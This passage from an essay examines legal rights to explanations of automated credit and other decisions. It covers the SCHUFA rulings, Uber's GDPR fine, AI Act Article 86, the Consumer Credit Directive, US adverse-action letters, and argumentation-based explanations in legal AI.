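Companies often object that an explanation would reveal their methods to competitors, and sometimes they are right. If Ana's lender told enough applicants what changes would have got them a loan, a competitor who collected the explanations could work out its lending formula.

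As a rule, Austrian law denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed in each case. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

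This gives CK some of the checking that the judgment otherwise leaves out, since an official can compare D&B's explanation with its actual method. But it helps only people who are willing to start a dispute. CK's dispute, over a phone contract worth €120 a year, began before 2019 and was still going on in 2025.

### When a score is itself a decision

The right to an explanation covers decisions, and a credit agency can argue that it doesn't make any. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates scores and leaves it to banks to decide whom to lend to. A bank could say that it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the scores, so an applicant might get no explanation from either.

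The Court of Justice closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a bank or other business that receives the score draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The agency must then explain the score.

To learn what caused her score, an applicant now first has to prove that the score caused her refusal, and she usually can't see what else the bank considered. Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed this problem on 21 October 2026 in four cases against SCHUFA. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that one claimant had received a letter with a table of percentages in 2023. His estimated probability of meeting his obligations varied between 2.13% and 22.43% in reports to the same bank, and the letter didn't explain why.

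Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, reports that SCHUFA had given the claimants their stored data, their scores from the previous twelve months and a risk rating for each type of data, but not its scoring method. Blasek (2025) describes the same gap in SCHUFA's usual answers, from which people learn roughly how the calculation works, for instance that it uses logistic regression, but not which facts about them count or how much.

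SCHUFA formally won all four appeals, and the higher court in Dresden must rehear the cases, but the reasoning mostly favours applicants. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the written judgments that SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other, if the score really decided whether a business would deal with the person. SCHUFA cannot refuse just by making a general claim that its method is secret.

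Such a rule requires more than a counterfactual. Under it, Ana could expect to learn that her income counted in her favour, that her missed payments counted against her, and how the lender weighed the two.

The judges also named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. According to Pfitzer, it can be enough proof that a refusal followed soon after SCHUFA sent the score. This is weak evidence that the score caused the refusal, since the bank might have had another reason, but applicants can rarely offer anything better. Schebitz, however, thinks consumers now face higher hurdles. Both can be right if Pfitzer is comparing the ruling with those of the stricter appeal courts and Schebitz is comparing it with the Dresden judgments it partly overturned.

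The judges doubted whether the right covers SCHUFA's "base score", which SCHUFA sends only to consumers themselves. No bank relies on that score, so no decision depends on it. But this limit could prove important, because an explanation of the score could help people plan, which was one of Vredenburgh's reasons for a right to explanation. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), warns against dismissing the judgments as outdated because SCHUFA is replacing its old model. SCHUFA introduced a new scoring method on 17 March 2026 (Huertas, 2026, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*), but the rules about who can demand an explanation will apply to the new scores too.

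### A clear reason for an unlawful decision

Even a complete explanation does not by itself make an automated decision lawful. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone, unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If a contract or consent permits the decision, the person can still demand that a human intervene.

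The Dutch data protection authority applied this prohibition to Uber and fined it €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or customer ratings that were too low, and permanently blocked those whose ratings stayed low. Blocked drivers lost their income from Uber. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has since stopped the violations and appealed against the fine.

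The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about its automated decisions. Better information would have fixed only that second violation. Even if Uber had given a driver a short, true and clear causal explanation, such as "We blocked you because your average rating fell below our limit", the decision would still have been unlawful if no person had taken part in it.

Other rules restrict what a decision may depend on. A German bill to implement the Consumer Credit Directive would ban the use of address data in credit scores. Bitkom (2026), a German industry association, objects that the ban has no exceptions. Lawmakers who pass such a ban are deciding whether a fact about someone ought to count, which no causal explanation can settle.

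### Decisions in which a person takes part

Many lenders use software to advise an employee who makes the final decision. If the employee really decides, the decision isn't solely automated, and the GDPR's right to an explanation probably doesn't apply. But if the employee almost always follows a credit agency's score, the right may still apply under the 2023 judgment. Two newer rules cover more of these cases.

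Article 86 of the AI Act applies when someone bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system. These generally include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The person affected can demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Since an employee may have helped make the decision, those elements could reasonably include the employee's own reasons, in which case an explanation of the software alone would be incomplete.

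*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* uses courts as an example. A program that decided cases by itself would fall under the GDPR, but courts mostly use programs that assist judges, such as one that helps Dutch judges write verdicts in criminal cases. Article 86 of the AI Act can cover those programs. It was added late in the legislative process, and the Act doesn't specify whether an explanation must be faithful to the system or only plausible. The Court of Justice's requirement that a company explain what it "actually applied" is a good argument for requiring faithfulness here too, although the judgment concerned a different law.

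Ana might have no right to an explanation under Article 86. The AI Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not cover a formula that the lender's staff devised. The article also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

The Act as adopted in 2024 made Article 86 apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, including those that define which systems are high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so postponing only those rules would leave its date unchanged, but it would be arguable whether it covered any systems yet.

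Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive suits Ana better. It applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, whether or not an employee takes part. She can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also state her view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the refusal. Member states had to apply national rules to this effect from 20 November 2026, so courts have had no time to interpret them.

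The directive links the explanation to human review, which Ana needs if her record is wrong. But the explanation is still causal. The directive requires the lender to describe the logic of its assessment and does not expressly require it to show that the logic is fair.

### Refusal letters in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals for decades, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach the required score. "You have 2 points and we require 5" would therefore not be a sufficient answer to Ana.

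The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender to give the reasons it actually used. If a scoring system counts the age of an applicant's car against him, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see what his car has to do with repaying a loan. If a network refused Ana because of her surname, the lender would have to write "surname" in the letter. The commentary doesn't require the lender to justify a reason, or even to say in which direction a factor counted. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

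The commentary permits several methods for finding the principal reasons in a scoring system. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. Suppose the average applicant earns €50,000 and has missed one payment, while those who only just pass earn €55,000 on average and have missed two.

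| Comparison group | Ana's shortfall on income | Ana's shortfall on missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 10 − 8 = 2 points | 6 − 3 = 3 points |
| Applicants who only just passed | 11 − 8 = 3 points | 6 − 6 = 0 points |

The first method puts her missed payments at the top of the list, and the second puts her income there. Both answers are contrastive, like SHAP values, but the letter doesn't have to name the comparison group. With only two inputs, the lender could list both, but with twenty, the choice of group could determine which reasons the applicant hears about, because the commentary says that giving more than four is unlikely to help her.

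The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 stating that lenders that use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons for adverse credit decisions. The Bureau can withdraw this guidance at any time, but the duty would remain because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B impose it.

The American letter is easier to get than an explanation under the European rules, but it contains less. An applicant doesn't need to start a dispute or prove that the score was decisive. But she gets only a few words per reason, and this rule gives her no right to have a person reconsider her case. If the refusal relied on a credit report, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets her get the report for free and dispute errors in it. For someone in Ana's position, that would probably be more useful than the list of reasons.

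### What reasons do in law

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) argue in *The Case Against Explainability* that an explanation of a machine's decision mostly can't do what a human official's reasons do, although all these rules are based on the assumption that it can. They identify four functions of reasons in law and examine whether explanations written for the people affected could fulfil them.

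| Function | How reasons serve it when a person decides | Why a technical explanation might not |
|---|---|---|
| Better decisions | Someone who has to give reasons takes more care and avoids decisions she couldn't defend. | A model is under no such pressure. |
| Due process | People learn what to argue against and can judge whether an appeal is worthwhile. | Methods such as SHAP give experts clues, which most people can't interpret, and companies can manipulate them. |
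| Respect for people as agents | Reasons treat people as able to understand and criticise a decision. | It is unclear whether a machine can show anyone respect. |
| Authority | People accept decisions more readily when they hear reasons. | It may serve this function too well. |

The last row is central to their argument. If explanations make people accept decisions without improving the decisions or helping anyone challenge them, a right to explanation could do more harm than good. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of several hundred papers, which found growing interest in explanations that increase trust or persuade people, and level or declining interest in explanations that show how a system works. The Irish experiment in which explanations reduced people's intention to appeal partly supports their worry.

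Their argument about better decisions is weaker. Other people's opinions don't influence a model, but the legal duty to explain falls on the lender. A lender that expects to have to write "surname" in thousands of letters has a strong reason to choose a different model. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues concede that designers and operators might feel some pressure, but expect it to be slight. That seems right if a lender can send any plausible reason, but wrong if the law requires the reasons that actually produced the decision and somebody checks.

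On due process, they are right that few applicants could read a SHAP chart, but none of these laws requires one. An applicant can understand "You missed two payments" without an expert's help. Their better point is that lender and applicant are opponents. An applicant wants an explanation in order to get the decision changed, so the lender has a motive to keep it vague. The lender also chooses the method that generates the explanation.

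If nobody could give a true and intelligible account of a model, one could conclude either that applicants should give up their right to an explanation or that lenders should stop using the model. The Court of Justice's ruling that complexity does not excuse a failure to explain favours the second conclusion, which Vredenburgh also reaches.

The law doesn't always require reasons. Jurors give none, and the law relies on deliberation to restrain them. Testing and outside audits might serve a similar purpose for models, though they would probably miss an isolated error like the one in Ana's record. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no alternative of their own.

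Technical explanations differ most clearly from legal reasons in being less general. A judge who gives a reason usually states a rule broader than the case, and people can hold her to it in later cases. A LIME weight describes one applicant and people very similar to her, and doesn't commit the lender to any rule for future decisions.

### Precedents, rules and arguments

Researchers in AI and law have tried to build explanations that more closely resemble legal reasons. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) compares several kinds of explanation.

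An explanation by precedent cites a similar past case, on the principle that similar cases deserve similar treatment. It is easy to follow, but people have to work out which similarities matter, whereas an explanation by rules states them. A program can represent a precedent as one rule for the plaintiff, one for the defendant and a third that ranks one above the other, much as Horty ranks defaults. Such a program cannot give an answer when two rules conflict for the first time or when no rule covers the case.

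Prajescu and Confalonieri prefer explanations by argument. They use a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, which divides an argument into six parts. For Ana's refusal, these might be

- the claim: the lender should refuse Ana;
- the qualifier: probably;
- the premises: she earns €40,000 and has missed two payments;
- the warrant: people with that income and record often fail to repay;
- the backing: the lender's figures on past loans; and
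- the rebuttal: unless her record is wrong.

The formula contains only the premises. Ana would need the warrant and the backing to judge whether the refusal was justified, and the rebuttal to know how to contest it.

A second technique, due to the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, records which arguments attack which others. In one of Prajescu and Confalonieri's examples, a driver has hit a pedestrian who crossed on a red light:

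| Argument | Made by | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| P1: The driver is at fault. | pedestrian | D1 |
| D1: The pedestrian is at fault. | driver | P1 |
| D2: The pedestrian crossed on red. | driver | P1 |
| P2: The pedestrian is a child who doesn't understand traffic rules. | pedestrian | D2 |
| D3: The pedestrian ran out unpredictably. | driver | P1 |
| P3: The driver had time to stop. | pedestrian | D3 |
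| D4: The driver reacted as well as he could. | driver | P3, P4 |
| P4: The driver was distracted. | pedestrian | D4 |
| P5: The driver was speeding. | pedestrian | D1 |

We can accept an argument only if the arguments we accept defeat everything that attacks it. Nothing attacks P2 or P5, so we accept both and reject D2 and D1. The rest depends on whether we accept P4 or D4. If the driver was distracted, we accept P3 and reject D3, and the driver is at fault. If he reacted as well as he could, we accept D3 and reject P3 and P1. We have already rejected D1 because he was speeding, so in that case neither side establishes its main claim.

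Prajescu and Confalonieri conclude that the pedestrian wins because those five arguments form the largest acceptable set. This seems to be a mistake, because Dung's "preferred" sets are the acceptable sets that can't be extended, not those with the most members, and both outcomes qualify. The correct result is also more useful to a court, because it reduces nine arguments to one question of fact, whether the driver did all he could. They think the driver must prove that he did, so the pedestrian wins if he can't.

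Some versions of the technique attach to each argument a value, such as protecting customers or being fair to a bank, and use the court's ranking of those values to determine which attacks succeed. This shows which standard settled the case. Someone still has to choose the ranking, just as someone has to choose a shopping robot's norms.

Explanations of this kind answer part of the case against explainability, since they give normative reasons in a form that people can challenge. But a program can also make them up after the decision, as in Justifiable AI. They then don't describe the procedure "actually applied", so they would fail as explanations under the GDPR. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues fear the persuasive effect of explanations, and Prajescu and Confalonieri themselves hold that the purpose of an argument is to persuade. They also say that testing with real courts still has to be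 done.

Such arguments may fit best in the review that the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive let people demand. Suppose Ana produces a bank statement showing that she paid on time. The lender replies that its records are usually accurate, and she answers that it has confused her with another woman of the same name. If the reviewer accepts her argument and grants the loan because of it, the argument both produces the new decision and justifies it.
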